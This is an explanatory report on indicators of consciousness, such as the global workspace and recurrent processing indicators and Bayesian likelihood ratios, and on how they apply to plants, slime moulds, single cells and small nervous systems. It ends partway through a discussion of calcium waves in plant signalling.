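# Indicators of Consciousness and Their Use on Plants and Simple Organisms

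## What is an indicator of consciousness?

An indicator of consciousness is a feature of a living thing or other system whose presence should raise an observer's estimate of the probability that the system is conscious, or whose absence should lower it. Researchers use indicators because few living things can tell us whether they feel anything. An adult human can say that a tooth hurts, but a bee, a climbing vine or a slime mould cannot.

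Researchers generally agree only that healthy, awake adults are conscious, according to Bayne, Seth and colleagues in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*. Researchers dispute when consciousness begins in infants, whether some unresponsive patients retain it and which animals have it. Most lists of indicators came from work on cases like these. Some researchers now apply these lists to plants, single cells and animals with a few hundred neurons.

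### Consciousness and sentience

The indicators concern phenomenal consciousness, the philosophical term for having experiences, such as seeing red or feeling cold. A being is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that being, whereas in everyday speech "conscious" can also mean awake or self-aware. A thermostat responds to cold, but hardly anyone supposes that it feels cold. Arguments about plants also depend on this distinction between responding and feeling.

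In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers distinguishes three uses of "sentience": consciousness in general, experiences that feel good or bad, and mere responsiveness to the senses, with or without experience. A seedling that bends towards a window is sentient in the third sense, whether or not it feels anything. Debates about animal welfare law generally concern the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, pleasure or boredom, and this is the most useful meaning of the word.

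Sentience in this sense requires consciousness, but a being could in principle be conscious without being sentient. Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who consciously see, think and pursue projects but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. No known human is like this. The closest real case he mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who has plenty of good feelings but feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. An indicator of conscious vision would therefore be weak evidence that an organism can suffer.

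### Why there is no direct test

People trust a pregnancy test because a later scan or birth shows whether it was right. A test for consciousness needs a similar check, but none exists for most organisms. As Bayne and colleagues remark, if researchers had an independent way to tell which members of a population are conscious, they would not need the test.

Researchers can check indicators of consciousness in humans against what people report. In backward masking experiments, a researcher flashes an image and immediately follows it with a second, so that viewers say they did not see the first. The researcher can then compare how the brain processes images that people report seeing with how it processes those they report missing. Tests for patients who cannot speak depend on reports indirectly. In the command-following test, doctors ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis while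 a scanner records brain activity, and they compare the result with recordings from healthy volunteers, who can report their experiences. Nobody can calibrate a test this way on a slime mould. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, concludes that no available empirical method answers the question of consciousness even for insects.

Behaviour cannot simply replace the report that an organism is unable to give. An animal that flees from heat is in some state that drives it away, but *Animal sentience* (Browning and Birch, 2022) points to evidence that even humans have some emotional states they do not consciously feel. Showing that a state is aversive therefore does not show that it hurts.

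### Applying a theory or collecting markers

Researchers have followed two main strategies. In the "theory-heavy" strategy, as Birch (2020) calls it in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, they develop a theory of consciousness from human evidence, then see which other organisms meet its conditions. Global workspace theory, for instance, ties consciousness to the wide broadcasting of information within the brain. This strategy is attractive because a theory explains why a particular feature matters.

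There is no agreed theory to apply, however. The philosopher Tim Bayne, in The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots*, recalls that he and the neuroscientist Anil Seth counted 22 neurobiological theories in a 2022 review that he calls highly selective. Birch identifies a difficulty that would remain even if one theory won. There is fairly good evidence that a complete human workspace is enough for consciousness, because people with one can report their experiences. But no other animal has one, and if researchers relax the requirement until a bee could meet it, the evidence from people no longer supports the theory. Branding, in *Can a marker approach exclude?*, compares the problem to studying only corkscrews and concluding that a bottle opener must have a screw. A guest with an air-pressure opener can refute that conclusion by opening the wine, but there is no equivalent way to demonstrate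 that a snail is conscious.

The other strategy is to collect markers (another word for indicators) without settling on a theory first. The philosopher Michael Tye defends a version of this strategy. He argues that if an animal responds to a harmful stimulus as humans do, and pain causes that response in humans, then pain probably causes it in the animal too, unless there is reason to think otherwise. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which describes consciousness in insects as a realistic possibility, relied heavily on behavioural markers, according to *Phenomenal interface theory*, a paper on basic forms of consciousness.

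Used without care, this reasoning attributes consciousness too readily. Birch notes that a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid a noxious stimulus after being surgically disconnected from the brain, and that a nematode worm with 302 neurons also learns avoidance. He thinks it credulous to infer consciousness from the avoidance alone, though he does not rule it out in either case. Tye's exception for cases where there is reason to think otherwise is meant to handle such examples, but deciding which reasons count seems to require a theory of consciousness, which the strategy was supposed to do without.

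Birch proposes a theory-light approach that falls between these two. It assumes only that conscious perception makes certain abilities easier, as it appears to in humans. One candidate is trace conditioning, in which a learner links two events separated by a gap, such as a tone and a puff of air to the eye a second later. A single ability of this kind proves little, as Browning and Birch note about honeybees, which can learn this way with smells. Bayne suggests instead that researchers revise theories and markers in light of each other as evidence comes in.

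### How an indicator shifts a probability

On either strategy, an indicator is evidence of consciousness but not proof. Negro and Mudrik's *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases* compares it to smoke, which is a good reason to suspect a fire. Smoke is stronger evidence the more often it appears when there is a fire and the less often it appears when there is none.

An indicator's sensitivity is the share of conscious systems that have it, and its specificity is the share of non-conscious systems that lack it. The two can differ, as with command following in patients. A patient who follows instructions is very probably conscious, so specificity is high. Conscious patients may still fail because they did not hear or understand the request, so sensitivity is lower.

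Dividing one rate by another gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable an observation is if the system is conscious than if it is not:

- ratio when the indicator is present = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)
- ratio when the indicator is absent = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

A ratio above 1 raises the probability of consciousness, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it alone.

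For example, suppose a researcher initially gives an organism a 10% chance of being conscious (the "prior"), then finds that it has a trait present in 80% of conscious systems and 20% of non-conscious systems, a likelihood ratio of 4. Out of 1,000 organisms with the same prior, 100 would be conscious and 900 would not. The trait would appear in 80 of the conscious organisms and 180 of the others. Since 80 of the 260 organisms with the trait are conscious, the probability rises from 10% to about 31%.

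If 60% of non-conscious systems had the trait, 540 of them would have it along with the 80 conscious ones, and the probability would rise only to 13%. If 80% had it, finding the trait would not change the probability. If a disconnected spinal cord is not conscious, the spinal cord experiments show that learned avoidance occurs in at least some non-conscious systems, which lowers its value as an indicator. The table gives these cases and two more, all with the same invented prior of 10%.

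| Conscious systems with the trait | Non-conscious systems with the trait | Ratio if present | Probability if present | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 82% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% | 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 53% | 9% |

The bottom row describes a trait that is rare everywhere but much rarer among non-conscious systems. Finding it raises the probability of consciousness from 10% to 53%, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 9%. This is because specificity in the formula cannot exceed 1, so the ratio for an absent indicator is always at least 1 minus the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 10%, the ratio is at least 0.9, and the trait's absence barely changes the probability. Fluent speech is probably an indicator of this kind. If most conscious animals cannot talk, a dog's failure to talk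 is almost no evidence against its being conscious.

Philosophers disagree about how to treat organisms that lack the indicators. Branding describes one camp that thinks such organisms are probably not conscious, and another, including the philosopher Kristin Andrews, that thinks we can conclude nothing either way. For the second camp, he suggests, markers are like a metal detector that can't detect titanium. The strictest form of this view can't be right, because if a trait is more common among conscious systems than non-conscious ones, its absence is more common among non-conscious ones. A missing indicator therefore always counts against consciousness to some degree. Branding makes a similar point about Andrews's comparison with a COVID test, since a negative result does make infection less likely. But the effect may be tiny, and calculating it requires knowing an indicator's sensitivity,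 the share of conscious organisms that have it, which nobody has measured outside humans.

The human figures also do not carry over to other organisms. Bayne and colleagues stress that an indicator's sensitivity and specificity depend on the population, and sometimes the indicator does not apply at all. The sniff test, another test for unresponsive patients, measures how much less air a person inhales when a smell is present, so it cannot be used on a vine, which has no nose. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sets a likelihood ratio of 1 for indicators that cannot be measured in a given system, and the vine's "failure" should have the same ratio.

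The numbers in real assessments come mostly from judgement. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy et al., 2026) combines 206 indicators and sets the strength of each link on a nine-point scale, drawing on published work and expert advice. It gives every system the same prior of one in six, partly to avoid prejudging which systems are conscious and partly to make differences between systems easy to see. With the same illustrative trait as before, a prior of one in six leads to a probability of 44%, and a prior of 1% leads to about 4%. Two people can therefore agree on what a plant experiment found and how strong the evidence is, and still reach very different probabilities because they started with different priors.

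### Plants, single cells and small nervous systems

The organisms in this report vary widely. Plants have many cells and mostly stay in one place, though a Venus flytrap can close in a fraction of a second. Bacteria are single cells without a nucleus. Single-celled eukaryotes, such as the pond-dwelling *Paramecium*, have a nucleus and are usually much larger. The best-studied slime mould, *Physarum polycephalum*, spends part of its life as one enormous cell with many nuclei, spread out in a web of veins. Sponges are animals that pump water through their bodies for food and have no neurons. Other animals have neurons, but not many. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm a millimetre long, has 302. By Birch's round figures, a bee has about a million and a human about 100 billion.

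A neuron is a specialised signalling cell that receives signals from other cells. If their combined effect is strong enough, it sends an electrical pulse along a thin fibre. The pulse usually triggers the release of a chemical at the far end, which excites or inhibits the next cell. The signal is fast, and it goes to particular cells instead of spreading to everything nearby. A nervous system is a network of neurons that joins the senses to the muscles and glands. Signals from different senses can meet there, later stages of processing can feed back to earlier ones, and connections can strengthen or weaken with experience.

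Organisms without neurons still use signals. Plants send hormones and electrical pulses through their tissues, and *Paramecium* swims backward when the voltage across its membrane changes. Many of the proposed indicators, however, describe things that a nervous system does.

It is hard to settle whether lacking an indicator should count against consciousness. *Paramecium* backs away from acid or strong salt solution, much as an animal in pain might. Browning and Birch presume that almost everyone will find it implausible that a single cell feels pain, because it has no central nervous system. But many of the same people think fish feel pain, though fish have no neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain most closely linked with human experience. Browning and Birch ask why lacking a central nervous system should block the inference from behaviour to pain when lacking a neocortex does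 not. They conclude that the science of consciousness cannot yet answer this without highly controversial assumptions.

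## How are indicators drawn from theories such as global workspace theory?

The theory-heavy strategy makes such assumptions explicit by taking its indicators from theories of consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the main lists of indicators drawn up this way. The list is meant for assessing AI systems, but researchers can look for most of the same indicators in an organism.

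Six of the fourteen indicators come from recurrent processing theory (RPT) and global workspace theory (GWT). Both theories draw on experiments in which people sometimes see a stimulus and sometimes miss it.

### Seeing and missing the same stimulus

In a masking experiment, researchers can vary the gap between a flashed image and the mask that follows it. People report seeing the image only when the gap exceeds a threshold, according to *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*. Below the threshold, the brain still processes the image, sometimes including its meaning. Researchers therefore look for what else happens in the brain when the person sees the image.

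Vision begins with what neuroscientists call the feedforward sweep, in which signals from the eyes reach the back of the brain and move quickly in one direction through a series of visual areas that extract the features of the scene. If the stimulus is strong or noticeable enough, later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, which is called recurrent processing. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who proposed recurrent processing theory (RPT), argues that the sweep alone is unconscious and that the return signals make perception conscious.

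Part of Lamme's evidence comes from masking, in which a second stimulus follows the first by about 40 milliseconds. The first stimulus still sets off a feedforward sweep, but according to *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, the sweep from the second suppresses recurrent processing of the first, and people do not see the first stimulus. When researchers use a magnetic pulse to disrupt recurrent processing while leaving the sweep intact, people cannot report seeing anything. *General and specific consciousness* reports that anaesthetised animals also keep feedforward processing but lose recurrent processing. Lamme adds that the sweep can categorise features, but that separating an object from its background seems to need feedback.

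Not every experiment supports recurrent processing theory (RPT). In a 2020 study, *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness*, researchers predicted that late magnetic pulses would suppress conscious perception, but found that conscious perception also depended heavily on early activity. A defender of RPT can reply that recurrent processing needs the early feed-forward sweep to start it, so disrupting the sweep stops both. The researchers doubt that anyone can cleanly separate activity that merely enables consciousness from activity that constitutes it.

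Global workspace theory (GWT), which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, holds that the mind contains many specialised systems, or modules, that work at the same time and mostly unconsciously. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it wins a competition to enter the workspace, a store of limited capacity whose contents all the modules can use. Someone who consciously sees a face can therefore name the person, walk towards them and remember them later.

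The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a version of GWT for the brain. They expect information to enter the workspace through a sudden change called ignition. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* shows how this could work in a simulated network. Every stimulus set off a short pulse in the two areas nearest the input, and for very brief stimuli the activity died out there. If the stimulus lasted beyond a threshold, the activity spread to two higher areas, which sent signals back down and kept it going.

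In people, supporters of GWT therefore expect seen and missed stimuli to produce brain activity that is similar at first and then diverges. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, which used recordings from inside people's brains, predicted that activity for masked and unmasked words would diverge between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the words appeared. *Are we ever aware of concepts?* puts the start of ignition at roughly 300 milliseconds. Butlin and colleagues report that many studies have found such late, widespread activity for seen stimuli, including in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

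Global workspace theory (GWT) and Lamme's recurrent processing theory disagree about the first 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, a plan for testing GWT, predicts that even missed stimuli will set off local recurrent processing in this period, as well as the feedforward sweep. If that is right, local feedback is not enough for consciousness. Lamme's supporters answer that the activity after this period may come from preparing to report a stimulus rather than from seeing it.

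Experiments on monkeys bear on this dispute. In one described by Butlin and colleagues, monkeys learned to look at one spot if they saw a faint stimulus and at another if they did not. Early visual areas registered the stimulus whatever the monkey did. Prefrontal activity matched the monkey's response, even when the monkey acted as though it had seen a stimulus that was not there. This experiment required a response, so it does not rule out the reporting explanation. In another, monkeys passively viewed a different image with each eye, which makes perception switch between the two. Researchers could still tell from prefrontal activity which image the monkey was presumably seeing.

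A third group of theorists objects to GWT for a different reason. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found two masking conditions in which people identified shapes equally well but differed in how often they said they had seen them. If, as GWT holds, broadcasting makes information useful for many tasks, a difference in consciousness should arguably show up in performance. Lau and others conclude that earlier studies may have confused being conscious of a stimulus with being good at responding to it.

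The supporters of GWT and of a rival, integrated information theory, later agreed on a joint test and on what would count as failure. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 participants and three methods of recording brain activity. GWT's supporters had expected ignition in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappeared, but it did not occur. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an October 2026 review, argues that poor measurement does not explain this, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared. A central prediction of integrated information theory failed too, and the team declared no winner.

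The missing ignition is evidence against a claim about when the human prefrontal cortex should become active. It is less directly relevant to the indicators, because Butlin and colleagues took only the idea of selecting and broadcasting information from global workspace theory, and none of their indicators refers to the prefrontal cortex.

### The indicators from RPT and GWT

The first indicator, RPT-1, is recurrence in the parts of a system that handle its input. In the brain, signals loop back to the same neurons. A computer can get the same result without a loop, by passing information through a chain of identical processing stages. Butlin and colleagues accept both arrangements for RPT-1 and call them algorithmic recurrence. Lamme told them that his theory allows this reading, although other researchers take RPT to require physical loops.

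A system meets indicator RPT-2 if its perception produces organised, integrated representations. A system that detects the colour red and a round shape would also have to represent a red ball as one object, separate from its background and in some position relative to other things.

Lamme also suggested to Butlin and colleagues a biological interpretation of recurrent processing theory, in which recurrence matters because it involves particular neurotransmitters and receptors. They set this interpretation aside because no computer could satisfy it. That reason does not apply to living things, which might have the relevant chemistry.

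The four GWT indicators build on one another:

- **GWT-1:** the system has several specialised modules that can work in parallel.
- **GWT-2:** the modules feed into a workspace that can hold less than they can collectively, so some form of attention has to select what gets in.
- **GWT-3:** whatever is in the workspace is available to all the modules.
- **GWT-4:** what the system selects next depends on its current state, so that it can consult one module after another to carry out a complex task.

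A one-way pipeline, in which several sensors feed into a narrow channel that leads to a motor, could have the first two properties. It would not meet GWT-3, which requires information to flow back to the modules that handle input. Butlin and colleagues illustrate GWT-4 with someone planning a dinner party, who looks in the fridge, recalls past events, and imagines how the food will taste and how the guests will get on, all while keeping the goal in mind.

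### The other eight indicators

Four indicators come from higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system in some way represents itself as being in that state. Butlin and colleagues concentrate on perceptual reality monitoring theory, a recent version in which the brain distinguishes reliable perceptual signals from noise and imagination. The remaining indicators come from attention schema theory, predictive processing, and arguments that a conscious being must act and have a body. Predictive processing is a general account of the mind rather than strictly a theory of consciousness.

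| Indicator | In plain words | Relation to other indicators |
|---|---|---|
| HOT-1 | Perceptual activity can have several sources, such as the outside world, imagination or random noise | HOT-2 and HOT-3 build on it |
| HOT-2 | A monitoring process separates reliable perceptions from noise | Builds on HOT-1 |
| HOT-3 | The system acts on general beliefs, and tends to believe perceptions that the monitor marks as reliable | Builds on HOT-2; entails AE-1 |
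| HOT-4 | Perceptual codes vary smoothly and use few units at a time, so that similar stimuli get similar codes | Independent |
| AST-1 | The system has a model of its own attention, which it uses to predict and control that attention | None listed |
| PP-1 | Perception works by predicting the input and correcting the errors | Entails RPT-1 and HOT-1 |
| AE-1 | The system learns from feedback and chooses outputs to pursue goals, especially competing ones | Follows from HOT-3 |
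| AE-2 | The system models how its outputs change its inputs, and uses the model to perceive or move | Makes AE-1 likely but not certain |

AE-1 requires learning because a system can produce useful responses without being an agent in any interesting sense. Butlin and colleagues cite the philosopher Fred Dretske, who used this condition to distinguish some animal behaviour from plant behaviour. He held that plants respond as they do because of evolution, not learning.

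Because some indicators follow from others, counting them separately can overstate the evidence. Suppose a researcher finds that an organism uses predictive coding (PP-1) and also counts RPT-1 and HOT-1, which follow from it. If each has a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplying the three gives 64, which raises a prior of 10% to about 88%. But the researcher has made only one discovery, and a ratio of 4 would raise the probability only to about 31%.

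GWT-3, GWT-4 and PP-1 all entail RPT-1, so an organism without recurrence in its sensory processing fails four of the fourteen indicators. These failures are not four separate pieces of evidence against consciousness.

### Deciding what belongs on the list

Butlin and colleagues asked what each theory requires for consciousness and, where they could, split the answer into conditions of increasing strength. They then worded each condition so that a researcher could check it in an AI system, which meant describing only what happens inside the system.

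Butlin and colleagues left self-maintenance off the list because of this rule. All living things repair themselves and regulate their internal chemistry, and some philosophers think consciousness depends on this. But two machines could perform the same computations even though only one maintains itself. The first might track its energy level and act to keep itself running, while the second goes through the same internal steps but an operator would keep it powered anyway.

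Leaving out self-maintenance does not put plants and single cells at a disadvantage relative to other organisms. All living things maintain themselves, so the feature has a likelihood ratio of 1 among organisms and would not help to tell them apart. It could matter only in comparisons between organisms and machines.

They also avoided listing similar conditions twice. For example, they considered an indicator for intentional agency, meaning action that depends on beliefs and desires, but dropped it because HOT-3 already covers most of it.

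Another omission is unlimited associative learning (UAL), the open-ended ability to learn new combinations of stimuli and actions. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg propose it as a sign that consciousness has evolved in a group of organisms. Butlin and colleagues worried that an AI system could acquire this ability through an architecture very different from an animal's, without the other features that make it a good sign in animals. Their objection concerns AI, so UAL could still be a useful sign in organisms.

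More generally, they avoid behavioural tests because developers can train AI systems to imitate people. A climbing plant has not learned to imitate people, so its behaviour is less misleading. Birch, one of the nineteen, had argued against applying ready-made theories to animals, and the group accept that animals differ from AI. We already have reason to think that animals closely related to us, or with complex behaviour, are better candidates, so we learn less from finding a similar architecture in them. By that reasoning, a plant would be a weak candidate even before anyone checked it for the indicators.

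### From the list to a probability

Butlin and colleagues claim only that systems with more of the indicators are better candidates for consciousness, whereas theorists often say that their conditions are necessary, or that several of them together are sufficient. Their confidence that a given system is conscious depends on how closely its processing resembles what a theory describes, how likely the theory is to be true, and how likely it is that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness.

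As a rough illustration, suppose a researcher gives GWT a 30% chance of being right, and computational functionalism a 50% chance if GWT is right. If there is then a 20% chance that an organism's processing is similar enough to a human workspace, multiplying the three gives a 3% chance that the organism is conscious. Other theories could add to this figure. Even an organism that matched GWT perfectly would get only 15% by this route, because the researcher doubts both GWT and computational functionalism.

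Butlin and colleagues treat some indicators as stronger than others. They suggest that RPT-1, GWT-1 and HOT-1 may be necessary for consciousness but do little to raise its probability when found alone. If recurrence is necessary, for example, a system without it cannot be conscious. By contrast, a dog's lack of fluent speech is almost no evidence against consciousness.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes its list of indicators as likely to change, and concludes that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), a journal paper that develops the method, allows for indicators from future theories.

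### Does the material matter?

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Butlin and colleagues disagree about how likely this view is to be true, but they adopt it as a working hypothesis, which lets them apply theories about the brain to machines.

On this view, consciousness depends on the sequence of steps by which a system processes information, so two systems that give identical answers by different methods could differ in consciousness. What a system is made of matters only because some materials cannot carry out the steps. Butlin and colleagues quote Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau's remark that "Swiss cheese cannot implement the relevant computations."

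To support the view, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person's behaviour would stay the same throughout, so if their experience faded or changed radically, they would act as though they had not noticed. Chalmers finds this implausible. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle and the neuroscientist Anil Seth think consciousness may depend on something about living organisms that no computation captures.

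If computational functionalism is true, the lack of neurons does not by itself rule out consciousness in a plant or a slime mould. Hormones, electrical pulses or flowing fluid could in principle support consciousness if they carried out the right computations. If the view is false, meeting the indicators is weaker evidence of consciousness in any system, although an organism might still have the biological feature that matters, which a computer might lack.

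### How much of the human case to keep

To apply GWT outside humans, a researcher must decide how closely a workspace has to resemble ours. The philosopher Henry Shevlin named this the specificity problem in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). The problem is how much human detail a theory should keep, which is unrelated to the specificity of an indicator.

On a narrow reading of global workspace theory, consciousness requires something very like the full human workspace, perhaps including modules for planning or remembering one's past. On a broad reading, it requires only that a system share selected information among its parts. Experiments on humans cannot show which reading is correct, a difficulty Birch raised about bees.

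Butlin and colleagues identify four things that GWT leaves unclear:

- which modules must have access to the workspace
- how similar selection, ignition and broadcasting must be to the human versions
- whether a system could have several workspaces, or one that reaches only some of its modules
- whether information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace or when other modules take it up

They hope animal research will help settle where consciousness begins. If many species turn out to share a distinctive kind of workspace that goes with abilities linked to consciousness in humans, it would be reasonable to draw the boundary there. In the meantime, a system that more closely resembles the human case is a better candidate for consciousness. This ranks systems but doesn't show where that boundary lies.

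SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The specificity problem* (2022) summarises four responses that Shevlin discusses in his paper. Conservatives require most or all of the human features, so they count only humans and perhaps a few other species as conscious. Liberals accept anything that fits the theory in its most general form. Incrementalists hold that consciousness comes in degrees, so an animal with a partial workspace is conscious to some extent. Rejectionists think there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious.

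The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends the last view. Philosophy of Brains' *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* presents the reasoning, which starts from the idea that consciousness is all-or-nothing. Broadcasting in the human brain is also all-or-nothing, because activity either crosses the threshold for ignition or does not. Across species, however, the systems that receive the broadcast resemble ours to varying degrees, and no natural line separates the creatures that are similar enough from those that are not.

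Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, accuses Carruthers of a double standard. Carruthers expects science to overturn the ordinary intuition that there is always a fact about whether consciousness is present, but he treats another ordinary intuition, that consciousness does not come in degrees, as beyond challenge. Birch also thinks that a wide range of animals may share a core broadcasting mechanism, which would give researchers something definite to discover. This second argument is weaker for organisms without neurons, unless they turn out to share the mechanism too.

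Shevlin proposes combining theories with markers. Researchers would first use markers such as trace conditioning to find organisms that might be conscious, then examine how those organisms work inside. SelfAwarePatterns describes Shevlin's example of the lancelet, a small fish-like animal that few people consider conscious. If lancelets passed some of the tests, researchers would search their nervous systems for the structures that theories of consciousness predict. The blogger objects that this seems to assume that consciousness needs a human-like architecture, when evolution often solves the same problem in different ways. The objection matters most for organisms without a nervous system, because researchers would first have to decide what could serve the same function.

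### Simple systems that meet the conditions

The broad reading also faces the minimal implementation problem, or small network problem. Almost any theory that describes consciousness as a kind of information processing has a version that a tiny system can satisfy.

A device could meet several of the indicators even though hardly anyone would think it conscious. It might have sensors for light, heat and touch that each send a reading to a single memory cell. The cell keeps only the strongest reading and sends it back to all three sensors, which adjust their sensitivity in response. The sensors work in parallel, as GWT-1 requires, compete for one place, as in GWT-2, and all receive the winning reading, as in GWT-3. Because the result flows back to the sensors, the device also has a form of RPT-1. If the stored reading also affects which sensor wins next, the device has a crude version of the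 attention in GWT-4, although it could not use this to carry out a complex task.

Shevlin gives the example of a network of computers running the protocol that synchronises their clocks. The computers share information globally in a very simple way, yet most people dismiss the idea that the network is conscious.

Supporters of most theories reply that their conditions apply only in the right context, such as a system that already has many mental abilities. But deciding how much of that context is necessary is the specificity problem again. Butlin and colleagues find it attractive to read the conditions moderately, so that they exclude the simplest systems without requiring a human brain, but admit that this reading may have no better evidence than the extremes. SelfAwarePatterns suggests that if several theories all let in simple systems, this might be a shared prediction that deserves attention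 rather than a flaw in each theory.

In practice, people reject the broadest readings of a theory because they are confident that clocks and simple circuits are not conscious. That confidence is a reasonable constraint on a theory, but it helps less with plants and slime moulds, because we were supposed to use the theory to find out whether they are conscious.

### Newer versions

Later researchers have tried to make the step from indicators to probabilities more explicit. The Digital Consciousness Model by Shiller and colleagues combines the judgements of many theories and viewpoints, called stances. The resulting probability for chickens seems "suspiciously low," they write. One cause is that some higher-order theorists believe consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mental states, which they think most animals lack. Someone confident that birds are conscious can give these stances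 little or no weight, which would also affect the result for any organism very different from humans.

In September 2026, Chandaria and colleagues proposed sorting theories into five levels, from the least to the most detailed description of a system. The first level is behaviour, and the second is the computations that produce it. The third is the physical pattern of cause and effect that carries out those computations. The fourth is the organisation of a living body, and the fifth adds the body's interaction with its environment. For example, two devices can run the same program on differently arranged hardware, so that they match at the second level but differ at the third.

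Supporters of different theories disagree about which level matters for consciousness. GWT and RPT can each belong to the second level, if the computation is enough for consciousness, or to the third, if the physical feedback loops are essential. Theories that tie consciousness to living bodies belong to the fourth or fifth level, so the scheme covers ideas that Butlin and colleagues excluded by assuming computational functionalism.

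Chandaria and colleagues estimate a probability at each level, then average these into an overall figure, weighting each level by how likely it is to be the one that matters. Evidence at one level also affects the estimates at others, though the model treats the links between levels as probable, not certain. They first considered a strict version in which the right organisation at a finer level guarantees the matching signs at coarser ones. Patients with complete locked-in syndrome are a counterexample, because they are conscious and their brains still carry out the relevant computations, but they cannot move or speak.

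In illustrations by Chandaria and colleagues, a human scores 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00, however the levels are weighted. A fly scores highly because the evidence for it is mostly at the fourth and fifth levels. For current AI language models, the figure ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and weights the levels. Chandaria and colleagues present this range to show how much the assumptions matter, not to estimate the true probability. They also accept that the specificity problem arises at every level, because asking whether a system has a global workspace already requires a view on which parts of the human version are essential.

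## Does a plant have anything like a global workspace or recurrent processing?

A plant has no neurons, so it would have to use other kinds of signals to meet the six indicators from recurrent processing theory (RPT) and global workspace theory (GWT). Botanists know a good deal about how those signals start and travel, but less about what the rest of the plant does with them.

### How a touch becomes an electrical signal

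Plant cells pump hydrogen ions out through their outer membranes, which leaves the inside negatively charged, at about −120 millivolts in a resting Venus flytrap cell. Sometimes a stimulus makes the voltage rise sharply and fall back, and the change passes from cell to cell. Biologists call this an action potential, the same term they use for the pulse in a neuron.

*The power of ionic movements in plants* (Hedrich and Kreuzer, 2025) describes the likely sequence in the flytrap. An insect bends one of the stiff hairs inside the trap, and a bend of 3 degrees is enough. The strain opens channels at the base of the hair, and calcium enters the cells there. This calcium probably makes stores inside the cell release more calcium, turning a small inflow into an all-or-nothing surge. The surge opens other channels, chloride ions rush out, and the voltage climbs. Potassium ions then leave, and the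 hydrogen pumps work harder until the voltage returns to its resting level. The electrical change and the calcium surge cross the trap at the same speed.

A Venus flytrap closes when a second action potential follows the first within 30 seconds. If the prey keeps struggling, the next few action potentials trigger production of jasmonic acid, a hormone that starts digestion. Hedrich's team studied a mutant flytrap called DYSCALCULIA, which fires normal action potentials but does not snap shut after two. A plant therefore needs both a signal and the machinery to respond to it.

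Wounds usually cause a different electrical change, the slow wave potential (or variation potential). *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020), a critique of claims that plants are conscious, reports that this potential varies in size and shape, can last more than five minutes and weakens as it travels. The paper puts its speed at only about a millimetre per second, compared with 0.04 to 0.6 metres per second for plant action potentials and 0.5 to 100 for animal ones. *Characterization of wound-induced electrical signals and reactive oxygen species in chickpea* gives slow wave speeds of 6 to 9 centimetres a minute in *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard often used in experiments, and 2 to 3 in pea seedlings.

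### Does the calcium wave only follow the sap?

A wave of calcium accompanies these electrical signals. Toyota, Spencer and colleagues (2018), in *Glutamate triggers long-distance, calcium-based plant defense signaling*, filmed it in *Arabidopsis* plants that make a protein which glows in the presence of calcium. When a caterpillar bit a leaf, or the researchers cut or crushed one, light spread from the damage at about a millimetre per second and reached other leaves within a couple of minutes (Hamilton 2018, *Blazes of light reveal how plants signal danger long distances*). Defence hormones rose in the distant leaves a few minutes later.

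Putting glutamate on the tip of one leaf also set off a strong wave. Mutants without certain glutamate receptors showed little response when the researchers wounded them. Glutamate carries signals between neurons in vertebrates, so the results made the plant's signaling look a little like a nervous system.

In a calcium wave, each cell could trigger the next, as in a nerve fibre, or the cells could respond one after another as a chemical washes past them. Bellandi, Papp and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion and bulk flow of amino acids mediate calcium waves in plants*, tested the second idea by cutting seedling leaves inside a droplet of fluorescent dye. The dye has no signalling role and moves only because the liquid in the veins carries it. The dye and the calcium wave travelled at similar speeds, with the calcium slightly ahead in 21 of 22 cases. The team had expected a lead of about that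 size, because some molecules in a moving liquid spread ahead of the main flow. Cutting a leaf under a drop of water also produced a faster wave than cutting a dry one.

Outside the veins the waves were far slower. They started at 7.5 micrometres per second after a wound and 11.8 after a touch, then slowed down. A substance spreading by diffusion slows in this way, because the distance it covers grows with the square root of time, or time to the power of 0.5. For the glutamate spreading from a wound, Bellandi and colleagues measured a power of 0.494.

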